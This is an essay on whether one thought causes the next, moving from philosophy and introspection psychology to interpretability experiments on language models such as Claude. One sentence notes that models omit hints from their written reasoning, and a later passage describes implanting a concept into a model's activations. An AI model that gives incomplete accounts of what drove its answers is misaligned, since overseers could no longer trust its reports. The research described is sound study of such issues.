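The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that Woodward's theory supports Kim. A test of the barometer has to move the needle while leaving the air pressure alone. To test whether wondering about Ann causes the thought of the birthday, we would likewise have to change the wondering while leaving its physical basis alone. That is impossible, because any change in the thought requires a change in the brain state that underlies it. On Woodward's original definition, there is then no proper intervention on the thought, so it doesn't count as a cause of anything.

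Woodward replied by amending the definition so that we have to hold other possible causes fixed only if they could vary independently of the one we are testing. Suppose a shelf collapses under a box of books. The weight of the box clearly brought down the shelf, even though nobody could change that weight while holding fixed the weight of everything in the box. The books are not a rival explanation of the collapse in the way that a loose screw would be.

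Baumgartner objected that the amended theory can't distinguish a thought that causes the next one from an idle thought whose brain state does all the causing, because every possible intervention would have the same results in both cases. He is right, so no experiment can settle the dispute between Kim and Woodward. But his objection also weakens the case for epiphenomenalism, since no possible observation would support the claim that the thought is idle.

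Even with the amendment, some hidden processes still compete with the conscious thought as causes. A background concern with Ann is one, like the loose screw, because it can be present when the thinker isn't wondering about her. We could in principle hold the concern fixed, change the wondering, and see whether the birthday still comes to mind. We can't do that with P, because the wondering consists of P on that occasion. Nietzsche's hidden causes may replace the conscious thought as the cause if they are like the concern, but if they are like P, they explain how the thought has its effects.

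### Wittgenstein's seeds

Kim's argument assumes that every thought depends on a brain state. Wittgenstein questioned this in remarks he dictated in late 1947, which his editors later published as sections 608 to 610 of *Zettel*. Klagge, in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*, notes that Wittgenstein cut the remarks out of the typescript and kept them for later use, so he took them seriously.

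Wittgenstein says that nothing seems more natural to him than to suppose that no brain process corresponds to associating or thinking. He imagines plants whose seeds always produce the same kind of plant they came from, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. Someone could tell what will grow only by knowing the seed's history, not by examining the seed. In the same way, the order in our speech and thought might come "so to speak, out of chaos". He thinks there could be psychological laws with no matching physiological laws, and that if this upsets our concepts of causality, "it is high time they were upset".

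Wittgenstein also asks why a natural law should not connect the beginning and end of a process without covering what happens in between. Russell had suggested much the same with mnemic causation. Wittgenstein calls it a prejudice to think that mental processes must run parallel to physical ones. He says that people who admit a psychological cause that doesn't work through the body imagine they are admitting a soul alongside the body.

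If he were right, the exclusion argument would not apply. There would be no underlying brain state to compete with the wondering as a cause, and the thought of the birthday could follow the wondering by a purely psychological regularity. We could still test whether changing the wondering would change the thought of the birthday, because the test doesn't require a physical link between them.

Real seeds contain something that corresponds to the plant, and altering a seed's DNA can alter what grows. Wittgenstein wrote before biologists knew this in any detail, and he needed only an imaginable case. Still, the example of real seeds shows why it is worth looking for an internal difference when two things that appear alike develop differently.

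In 2008, Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients watched short film clips and later said which ones they remembered, in any order. Some neurons that had responded strongly to a particular clip became active again a second or two before the patient mentioned it. In 2005, Sean Polyn and colleagues had scanned people who were recalling famous faces, famous places and everyday objects. Brain activity typical of one category tended to reappear several seconds before people recalled something from that category.

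These results are correlations for a few kinds of memory. They don't show that every thought has a counterpart in the brain, and no finite set of results could. But researchers found these regularities by assuming that there was a counterpart, whereas Wittgenstein's supposition gives no guidance about where to look or what to expect. His suggestion remains possible, but it is now harder to regard as the natural one.

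### How many thoughts are there?

Riccardi's M3 and M5, like Kim's A and B, are separate items that one can label and count. James doubted that consciousness contains such items. He compared the stream of thought to the life of a bird, which alternates between flying and perching. The perchings are "substantive parts", such as a mental image of Ann, which a person can hold in mind for a while. The flights are "transitive parts", in which the person is aware of passing from one thing to another or of how they are related. James says we should speak of a feeling of "and", "if" or "but" as readily as of a feeling of blue or cold.

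We overlook the flights because they are hard to observe. If we stop a flight of thought to examine it, it is no longer a flight, and if we wait for it to finish, the conclusion takes our attention instead. James compares the attempt to turning up a gas lamp quickly enough to see the darkness. We also name each thought after its most prominent object, which makes the flights even easier to overlook. A thought we call "the thought of Ann" may also include a faint awareness of the calendar, the weather and our own posture.

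Suppose the thinker passes from the thought of Ann (A) to a vague sense that something is coming up soon, and then to the thought of her birthday (B). There may be no correct answer as to whether the vague sense is the end of A, the beginning of B, or a thought of its own. A cause and its effect have to be distinct, so if A and B overlap, it may make little sense to ask whether one caused the other.

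But we can ask about causes without dividing the stream into a definite number of thoughts. Nobody can say exactly how many gusts there were in a storm, yet the wind at three o'clock can bring down a tree a minute later. Similarly, the thinker may have been wondering about Ann at noon, and the birthday may have come to mind by 12:01. These are distinct facts about the thinker, and the second may depend on the first even if the stream has no sharp boundary in between.

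James's point that no two thoughts of the same thing are quite alike raises a more serious problem. Wondering about Ann with the calendar faintly in mind may lead to the birthday, while wondering about her with a hospital in mind may lead to her bad knee. "Wondering about Ann", like "total cholesterol", then covers several states with different effects. A more specific conscious state, for which the thinker has no name, may have brought the birthday to mind.

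## Can people tell what led them from one thought to the next?

If the state that brought the birthday to mind has no name, the thinker can't mention it when a friend asks why she thought of the birthday. She will probably answer anyway, perhaps by saying, "I was wondering how Ann was, and that reminded me." She is claiming that she wondered about Ann, that she did so before she thought of the birthday, and that the wondering brought the birthday to mind. Even if she is right about what she thought and in what order, she may be wrong about whether one thought caused the other.

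Anscombe held that people usually know such mental causes without observation. Psychologists can test this by controlling one of the causes and then asking people what influenced them.

### Ocean, moon and Tide

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs. The experimenters had chosen some of the pairs to make certain answers more likely in a later task. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean–moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs had the expected effect. On average, students gave the target word 20 per cent of the time if they had learned its pair and 10 per cent if they hadn't.

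The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but hardly any mentioned a pair as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

Those students may not have known either. Suppose 20 out of 100 students who learned a pair gave the target word, compared with 10 out of 100 who didn't learn it. The pair then led to about 10 of the 20 answers. If 5 students say the pair influenced them, the number who claim an influence is 50 per cent of the number actually influenced. In the experiment, this figure ranged from 0 to 244 per cent across target words, so for some words far more students said they were influenced than probably were.

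The same arithmetic suggests that the students who never mentioned the pairs may not all have been wrong. On the average figures, about half of those who gave a target word after learning its pair would have given it anyway. Even a student influenced by the pair could truthfully mention his mother. In a model like ACT-R, years of seeing the box would raise the activation of "Tide", and "ocean" and "moon" would raise it a little more, so his explanation would be true but incomplete. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some other cause may often have mattered more than the one they controlled.

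### Maier's two cords

Nisbett and Wilson also draw on an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but Maier kept asking for another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked around the room and casually set one cord swinging. The person then typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

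When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the people mentioned the moving cord. Before giving this hint, Maier had shown some of them a weight twirling on a cord. He had found that the twirling weight didn't help, but all of these people credited it and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

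The professor may well have pictured monkeys, and the picture may even have helped. But he didn't mention the hint, and researchers find that language models also leave out hints in their written reasoning.

### Judging by what seems plausible

Nisbett and Wilson think that people report the causes of their thoughts by judging what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by finding the causes in memory. They make these judgments using theories mostly picked up from their culture. For example, seeing a weight on a cord seems a likely source of a solution that uses one. People also find it plausible that they thought of Tide because the brand is familiar, but not that a pair of words from a memory test brought it to mind.

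If this is right, outsiders should give the same answers as the people who had the thoughts. Nisbett and Wilson described the word-pair experiment to people who hadn't taken part and asked them to guess which pairs would affect which answers. These guesses tended to agree with the students' reports, but both the guesses and the reports tended slightly to disagree with the real effects.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea more strictly. Women read a long job application in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. For ratings of her intelligence, their reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But people who had read no application, and only said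 how such facts would affect them, did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how much the readers liked her, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at −0.31. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if an outsider couldn't have matched it.

Critics thought the experiments proved less than this. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the review of earlier research was selective and that the results could reflect demand characteristics, the clues participants use to work out what an experimenter expects. For example, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson admit that these shoppers may have been afraid of looking foolish. The 1981 paper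 also objects to the use of outsiders. An outsider might guess correctly because she knows from experience how her own mind works, so her success doesn't show that insiders lack such knowledge.

Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know the contents of their minds, such as what they are attending to, but they think people can't observe the process that produces those contents. An acquaintance of theirs said he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They reply that this only pushes the question back a step, because he can't say how he recalled his uncle's surname. That is a fair point about the mechanism of memory, but if his report is true, we still learn that thinking of his uncle's surname led him to his mother's maiden name.

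### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

The psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that in most of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson review, researchers asked the wrong questions at the wrong time. On their account, people can report what they are attending to, which short-term memory holds for a few seconds. Someone who thinks aloud while she works only has to put this into words, but someone who explains herself later has to retrieve it from long-term memory. If she can't, or if she never attended to it, she infers an answer. People couldn't have answered some of the questions from memory at all. For example, a student can't remember why he behaved differently from students in another group, because he never compared himself with them.

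Ericsson and Simon also found a neglected detail in Maier's results. The people who failed to mention the hint were those who described the solution as coming in a single step. A thought that leads straight to an action may occupy attention too briefly for anyone to report it. In 1937 the psychologist Durkin had people think aloud while solving block puzzles. Solutions sometimes seemed to appear suddenly, but the recorded speech always contained the steps that led to them.

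Better questions have also revealed associations that people seemed not to have noticed. Suppose someone learns the pair CEF–table and then the pair table–spoon. She will learn CEF–spoon faster than someone who hasn't learned the earlier pairs, presumably because "table" connects the two. In a 1952 study, none of the participants described using a middle word like "table". But in 1966 Dean and Martin went through the final list of pairs one by one, asking people what came to mind and how they had learned each pair. Most people reported at least one of the middle words, and the faster learning seemed to depend on using them. People who had practised the list for ten extra rounds reported fewer middle words, as though the step had become automatic.

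This is fairly direct evidence that people can report a thought that led them from one item to another, because their reports correlate with a difference in learning. It isn't conclusive, since someone with a good memory might both learn the last list quickly and recall the middle terms when asked. But it does show that people may fail to mention such a thought because of what they were asked, rather than because they don't know it.

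Reports during a task also seem to be better than reports after it. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), people who spoke while making a decision reported more, and gave more insight into its steps, than people who described it afterwards. However, speaking may change the thinking. Smagorinsky claims that thinking reaches a new level of articulation when people put it into speech. Ericsson and Simon (1998) reply to Smagorinsky in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, and their model implies that speaking affects thinking only if the instructions make people attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. Even if they are right, a perfect record of someone's thoughts, like the recordings of wandering minds, would show only the order of the thoughts.

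### How well people know what drove their choices

Recent experiments have tested people's accounts of their choices against the choices themselves. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The participants then said how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices. The correlation between the two averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. When people chose between films, it averaged 0.57. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted, on average, a correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

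Morris and colleagues then showed one participant's choices to another person and paid this observer for accurate estimates of the weights. The observers' estimates correlated with the best-fitting weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The choosers therefore seem to have known something they couldn't have learned just by watching their own choices. They were worse at describing their overall method, such as whether they had relied on a single feature. Between 35 and 47 per cent got this right, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

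The conditions helped people notice how they were choosing. The features were clearly visible, people made a hundred similar choices, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The researchers also hadn't planted an influence that people were likely to miss, like "ocean–moon".

In a student thesis, Farber (2026) found weaker evidence that people can tell what influences their choices. In the study, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine features, and they also ranked those features. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the feature that had apparently influenced their choices most, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance. But 27 choices give only a rough idea of what influenced each person, and the rankings may reflect what people think should matter about food rather than what they believe drove their choices.

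People may be able to get better at telling what led them from one thought to the next. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss many of their own mental processes because they are attending to something else, just as people busy with a task in an experiment failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Part of his evidence comes from research on choice blindness. An experimenter secretly swaps the photograph a participant chose for one she rejected, and the participant often explains why she prefers it. People who have had a guided interview about their experience are fooled less often. But someone can remember which photograph she chose without knowing why she chose it, and Morris himself calls the experimental evidence "suggestive at best".

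### Freud and the forgotten "aliquis"

Sigmund Freud thought that people could uncover causes they had not noticed by saying whatever came into their heads. His best-known example is in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901). On holiday, he met a young Jewish man who complained about the poor prospects of his generation. The man ended by quoting a line from Virgil's *Aeneid* in which Dido, whom Aeneas has abandoned, calls for an avenger to arise from her bones: "Exoriare aliquis nostris ex ossibus ultor." He left out "aliquis", which means "someone", and reversed "nostris ex". Freud supplied the missing word, and the man challenged him to explain why he had forgotten it.

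Freud asked him to say, without criticism, everything that "aliquis" brought to mind. The man divided the word into "a" and "liquis", and thought of relics, liquefying and fluid. He then thought of Simon of Trent, a child whose death Christians had blamed on Jews, and whose relics he had seen. He went on to an article about St Augustine's opinion of women, then to an old gentleman called Benedict, and then to St Januarius. A church in Naples keeps this saint's blood, and believers expect it to turn liquid on a particular day and become agitated if it is late. The man then hesitated, because he had thought of a woman from whom he might soon hear some awkward news. Freud correctly guessed that her period was late.

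Freud pointed out that the man had mentioned saints whose names recall months of the year, and blood that ought to flow on a certain day. He thought the man had been wishing for descendants who would avenge his people, but was also afraid that he was about to have one. Freud claimed both that "aliquis" had led the man to this worry in conversation and that the worry had earlier interfered with the quotation and made him forget the word. The man confirmed the worry but asked whether the rest might be chance.

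### Other routes to the same worry

The Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro offered a simpler explanation in a 1974 book, published in English as *The Freudian Slip*. People who copy or quote a text tend to replace unusual wording with more ordinary wording. "Aliquis" is grammatically awkward in Virgil's line, which makes sense without it, and "ex nostris" is the more ordinary word order. Someone with no worries might therefore have made the same two mistakes.

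Timpanaro then showed that other words in the line could have led the man to the thought of the pregnancy just as well. If he had forgotten "exoriare" ("arise"), he could have gone from arising to birth. From "ossibus" ("bones"), he could have gone to the relics of saints, and from there to St Januarius and the blood.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the man's associations would have led to the worry 95 per cent of the time if the worry had made him forget the word. If he had been just as worried but had forgotten the word because of the grammar, they might still have led to the worry 90 per cent of the time, because thoughts keep returning to a strong concern. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely, and then learned that the associations did lead to the worry, should raise the probability of Freud's explanation only from 50 to about 51 per cent.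 Timpanaro didn't establish that the true figures are anything like this, since he made up the routes himself. But Freud didn't try the other words, so he had no grounds for assuming that they would have led anywhere else.

In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that Freud's conclusion would not follow even if free association had revealed a hidden worry. To show that the worry caused the forgetting, Freud would have needed to know, for example, whether people with such a worry forget such words more often than others. Grünbaum later compared a link in theme to footprints. We can infer from foot-shaped marks on a beach that a person walked there, but only because we also know that wind and water hardly ever make marks of that shape.

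The British philosopher Jim Hopkins replied that everyone successfully infers causes from connections of content. When a woman fills a glass and drinks, we conclude that a desire for water caused her to do it, because her action matches that desire. We don't need a control group, and we could hardly understand other people if we did. Hopkins made the same case for dreams, using one of Freud's examples. When Freud ate anchovies in the evening, he would dream of drinking and then wake up thirsty. The dream fits the thirst so well that thirst is the obvious explanation for it.

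Hopkins is right that content can be evidence of causation, but in the case of thirst we also have other evidence. We already know from long experience that thirsty people drink more than others, and Freud said he could produce the dream whenever he liked by eating salty food, so he was in effect intervening on the thirst. We have no similar evidence for "aliquis". Its connection with the late period runs through half a word, several saints and a container of blood, and such routes can join almost any two topics. A fit in content is therefore evidence of a cause only to the extent that it would seldom arise without one.

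### Which reports deserve trust?

Freud's companion was a good witness to what he had thought. We can generally trust a sincere report that a thought occurred, especially if the person gives it immediately or while thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a report is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. If the thinker doesn't mention glancing at the calendar, that is only weak evidence that she didn't.

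People can usually report the order of two thoughts reliably if the thoughts were clearly separate and have just occurred. When the thoughts come close together, people may have no basis for judging their order. The professor in Maier's study said that the image of monkeys and the solution appeared simultaneously, so he couldn't have said which came first.

Her claim that one thought produced the other needs more support. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm one found them attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said these features had made them like him less. They knew how they felt about the teacher and his accent, but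 they were wrong about which feeling had caused the other.

If someone says "Wondering about Ann reminded me of her birthday", she is saying what an outsider would guess, so she might say it whether or not it was true. Suppose she says instead that wondering about Ann made her picture a blue teapot, and that the teapot made her think of the birthday because she gave it to Ann last March. An outsider could not have guessed this, so it is much better evidence of how she got from one thought to the next. But a background concern with Ann could still have produced both thoughts. To find out, someone would have to make her think of the teapot when Ann was not already on her mind, and see whether she then thought of the birthday.

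## What carries a language model from one step to the next?

Nobody can make a person think of a blue teapot without changing anything else in her mind. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model, a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They can read the numbers the program computes, change some of them, and see what it writes next. This is informative even if language models don't think, because a model goes through a sequence of states, and we can ask whether one state brings about the next.

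### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the text so far, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. It uses the final activations at the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

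Suppose the text so far is "Ann was born on 12 March. Today is 10 March. Her birthday is in". The model might give "two" a probability of 0.9. If the program picks "two", the model computes new activations for that token and uses them to calculate a probability for "days".

Almost all current language models are transformers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main kinds of component in a transformer. One processes the information at each position in the text separately, and the other, attention, moves information between positions. When a model writes, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones.

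One step can affect the next by two routes. The activations at "in" determine the probability of "two", and once "two" is in the text, it affects everything that follows. But the model also stores the activations at "in", and later positions can use them directly through attention. The activations at "in" could be a common cause of "two" and "days", even if "two" also helps to produce "days". Researchers can separate the two routes by changing either the written word or the earlier activations while holding the other fixed.

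The stored activations depend only on the text and the model's fixed settings, so anyone who runs the same model on the same text will get the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. A woman's diary of her thoughts may leave out her background concern with Ann, but someone could recover any such concern in a model by running it again on the text. The stored activations still have an effect of their own, since changing them can change what the model writes later.

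### Attention as retrieval

Attention finds information in earlier parts of the text by similarity. The current position produces a list of numbers called a query, which works like a cue. Each earlier position has a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The formula is

weight of item i = e^(q·kᵢ/√d) ÷ the sum of these terms for all items

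output = weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …

The query and the key are each a list of d numbers. Multiplying each number in the query by the corresponding number in the key and adding up the results gives q·k. The more similar a key is to the query, the larger its item's share of the output.

Suppose a model has read Ann's and Ben's birthdays and today's date, and the text continues "Ann's birthday is in". In this invented example, each list has four numbers, which stand roughly for Ann, Ben, birthday and today. The query is (2, 0, 2, 0), and √d is 2.

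| Earlier item | Key | q·k | q·k ÷ 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's birthday, 12 March | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.844 |
| Ben's birthday, 3 June | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.114 |
| Today's date, 10 March | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.042 |

If the values stand for the months, the output is 0.886 March and 0.114 June, so the model will probably write "March". With a query about Ben's birthday, (0, 2, 2, 0), the first two weights would swap, and the model would probably write "June".

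ACT-R, the model of human memory, uses a similar formula to turn activations into chances of recall, but it recalls one item at a time, whereas attention mixes items together. The links in ACT-R also come from past experience. A language model learns in training how to compute queries and keys, but it computes them anew from each text, so it can connect Ann with 12 March after reading one sentence about her.

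In *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (2020), Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the attention formula is also one step of a newer kind of Hopfield network, whose units can take any value, not only +1 or −1. Its stored patterns serve as both keys and values. If the network has stored the three keys in the table and the cue is (2, 0, 0, 0), which stands for Ann alone, the output is about (1.6, 0.2, 1.9, 0.2). The network has filled in the birthday, as a smell may bring back the memory of a whole kitchen.

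Later work extended this connection. In 2021 Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield showed how a network with connections only between pairs of neurons could follow the same formula. In 2023 Benjamin Hoover and colleagues built the Energy Transformer, which repeats one memory-like step until it settles.

An ordinary transformer doesn't settle in this way. It applies attention once in each layer, with new queries, keys and values each time, and other components process the result. Ramsauer and colleagues also found that many attention units in an existing language model averaged over many items instead of retrieving one. So the formula shows only that one component of a transformer works like an associative memory.

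### From Dallas to Austin

A transformer can also go through several steps before it writes a single token. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". It might have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it might have learned to produce "Austin" after words like these.

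To find out, they built a second model that imitates the first but has parts that are easier to interpret. These parts are 30 million "features", each active only occasionally, and often for a recognisable topic such as Texas. The researchers traced how features affected one another on the way to the answer. In the second model, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

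They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

The psychologists who studied "lion" and "stripes" could only infer that people had linked the two words through "tiger". Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's middle step, Texas, and saw the answer change. They also found signs of a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the step through Texas was one cause of the answer but not the only one.

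The researchers' method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to report successes. Their imitation of the original model is imperfect. It also copies the original's attention weights without explaining them, so it doesn't show why the model attended to one earlier position rather than another. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is the firmest result because it occurred in the original model.

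### Planning a rhyme

The same researchers found that activations can affect words well beyond the next one. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probability of the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. They found planned words like these in about half the poems they studied, though their method may have missed others.

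Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a similar case in a later model. The model ended a couplet with "the coming fight", and a representation of "fight" was present at the start of the line. When they replaced this representation with one of "light", the model wrote "the morning light". The plan was therefore a common cause of "coming" and "fight". The model chose "coming" partly because it was planning to write "fight", although a reader might suppose that "coming" led it to "fight".

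Another of their experiments isolates the route through stored activations. They told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected one. They then added a representation of "lightning" to the activations at the user's message, without changing the message's words. The model named lightning as the thought it had detected, though it didn't mention lightning elsewhere in its reply. When they implanted other words, the model also named the implanted word in most trials.

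### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues found representations like that of "fight" with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a tiny change to the activations in a given layer would affect the probability of each token, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gives, for every token, a pattern of activation that tends to make the model write that token at some point. The pattern for "spider", for example, can be present when the model isn't about to write "spider".

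In one test, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar replacements in 50 questions that needed an unwritten middle step. The answer changed to match the new middle step in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with each of two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

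Exchanging the middle step, "spider", took effect earlier than exchanging the answer directly, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This counts against the possibility that the pattern for "spider" already contains something of the answer 8, and that exchanging it introduces something of the answer 6. If that were so, both exchanges should work in the same layers. In an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 became prominent in successive layers, in the order a person would calculate them.

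The patterns that the lens finds make up only a small part of the activations. To test whether this part matters more than the rest, the researchers used a different method to find representations of middle steps, then split each one into the part that the lens could describe and the remainder. Across 90 questions, exchanging the part that the lens could describe changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, though it accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the representation. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer as intended in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the other part.

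Other tasks don't depend on these patterns, even when the patterns are present. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. Finding a representation in a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it for the task at hand, just as a thought that occurs to someone need not lead to her next one.

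A failed exchange is harder to interpret. The lens finds only concepts that a single token can express, and exchanges with number words mostly failed. The model may represent small numbers in a form that the lens misses, or it may calculate with them in another way. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose activations outsiders can't examine in the same way.

### Reasoning without text

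Some researchers train models to take several steps before writing anything. In a method called Coconut, the model uses its final activations at each step as the next input, instead of choosing a token. Another method, CODI, trains a model so that its activations at certain points match those of a model that writes out its reasoning. Each unwritten step is a list of numbers that researchers can change.

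In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li, Bai and colleagues studied models of both kinds that take six such steps. They assumed that each step could depend on the question and on all earlier steps. To test a step, they set its numbers to zero, let the model carry on, and checked whether its answer changed. On school mathematics problems, zeroing a step changed 10 to 20 per cent of the answers or more for several of the models. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10 per cent. The step that mattered most was often one in the middle.

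A step can contribute to an answer even if removing it makes no difference, because the other five steps may make up for it. In the same way, the photograph brought Ann's birthday to mind, even though the phone would have done so just afterward. These figures also count any change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

Li and colleagues then measured how much each step affected what the model would answer if it stopped at a later step. They did the same for models that write out their reasoning, by changing the activations at the end of each written step. In those models, at least 60 per cent of the total influence was from one step to the next. Six steps make fifteen pairs, five of them adjacent, so an even spread would have given 33 per cent. The models that reasoned without text were less like a chain, because an early step often affected a late one without working mainly through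 the steps between them. This was especially true of Coconut, where an early step often affected the last one directly.

Li and colleagues also looked at yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different attempts. From an early step, the model's output probabilities strongly favoured one answer. Yet a simple program they trained to read the model's activations found support for both answers until the last step. This suggests that the losing answer remained available for a while, but it doesn't show that the model was still using it, since the program might detect information that the model no longer used.

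Setting a step to zero may put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, but Li and colleagues found much the same pattern when they tried five other ways of disturbing a step in two cases. Their results show how influence can spread in one kind of small model, with six steps and at most four billion parameters. Larger models or longer reasoning may work differently.

### Is it association or inference?

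Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, says in IBM Think's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* that such reasoning structures "look a lot like associative memory". The Dallas experiment fits this description, because "Texas" and "capital" together produce "Austin", just as Ann and the calendar together can bring a birthday to mind.

The experiment shows that the representation of Texas helped to cause the answer. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" could reflect inference, since Nina's conclusions also change when her premises change, but someone who merely associates California and capitals with Sacramento would make the same change. No rule of logic leads from "Dallas is in Texas" to "Austin" without the further premise that Austin is the capital of Texas, and the model might have used that premise or only a learned link.

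The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher Cameron Buckner among those who come close to a purely associationist view of the mind. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), Buckner defends a moderate empiricism, the view that minds get knowledge from experience with the help of general faculties such as memory, attention and imagination. He thinks that artificial networks with parts resembling these faculties can do much that critics thought association could not do. On his account, a transformer could be associative and still do more than move between commonly paired ideas, such as salt and pepper.

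Eric Mandelbaum is more demanding. With Jake Quilty-Dunn and Nicolas Porot, he argued in 2023 that much of human and animal thought is structured like sentences. One mark of this structure is that roles are independent of what fills them, so anybody could take either role in "Audrey wronged Max".

A network made of associative links might still have this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that such a network can run a conventional computer program, just as a machine made of simple switches can do algebra. Whether a network has the structure depends on how its transitions relate to what it represents, and a description of its links doesn't settle that.

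The encyclopedia also discusses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of computation. One kind works only for particular contents, as when a network learns to go from certain edges and textures to "dog". The other works the same way for any content, as rules of logic do. Shea includes in the second kind some learning systems that use a single method to compare a new situation with all their stored ones. Attention seems to belong there too, since it uses the same formula for Ann and for Dallas. But comparing things by similarity differs from following their logical structure, so attention falls between the clear cases of association and inference.

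One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing whether roles and fillers are independent. They made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", whether the model had to give the capital, the language or the continent, and in their example it answered correctly for China each time. Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. One representation can therefore serve several operations, but not reliably. The result also doesn't rule out that the model learned a separate link for each combination, such as China and capital.

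A better test uses connections that the model can't have learned in training. If someone tells a current model that Texas has just moved its capital to Houston and then asks for the capital, it will usually answer "Houston". Reading a sentence doesn't change the model's weights, so its link from Texas to Austin remains. Locke thought that argument couldn't undo an association, but here the new statement overrides one without undoing it. An associationist could still reply that attention has merely retrieved a more recent associate of Texas.

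Lindsey and colleagues describe a study by Nikankin and colleagues, which concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many separate patterns that each push towards certain answers. Another study, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, found that models also add by a more general method, representing numbers as points on a spiral and rotating them. Using heuristics looks more like association and the spiral method more like following a rule, but one model could use both.

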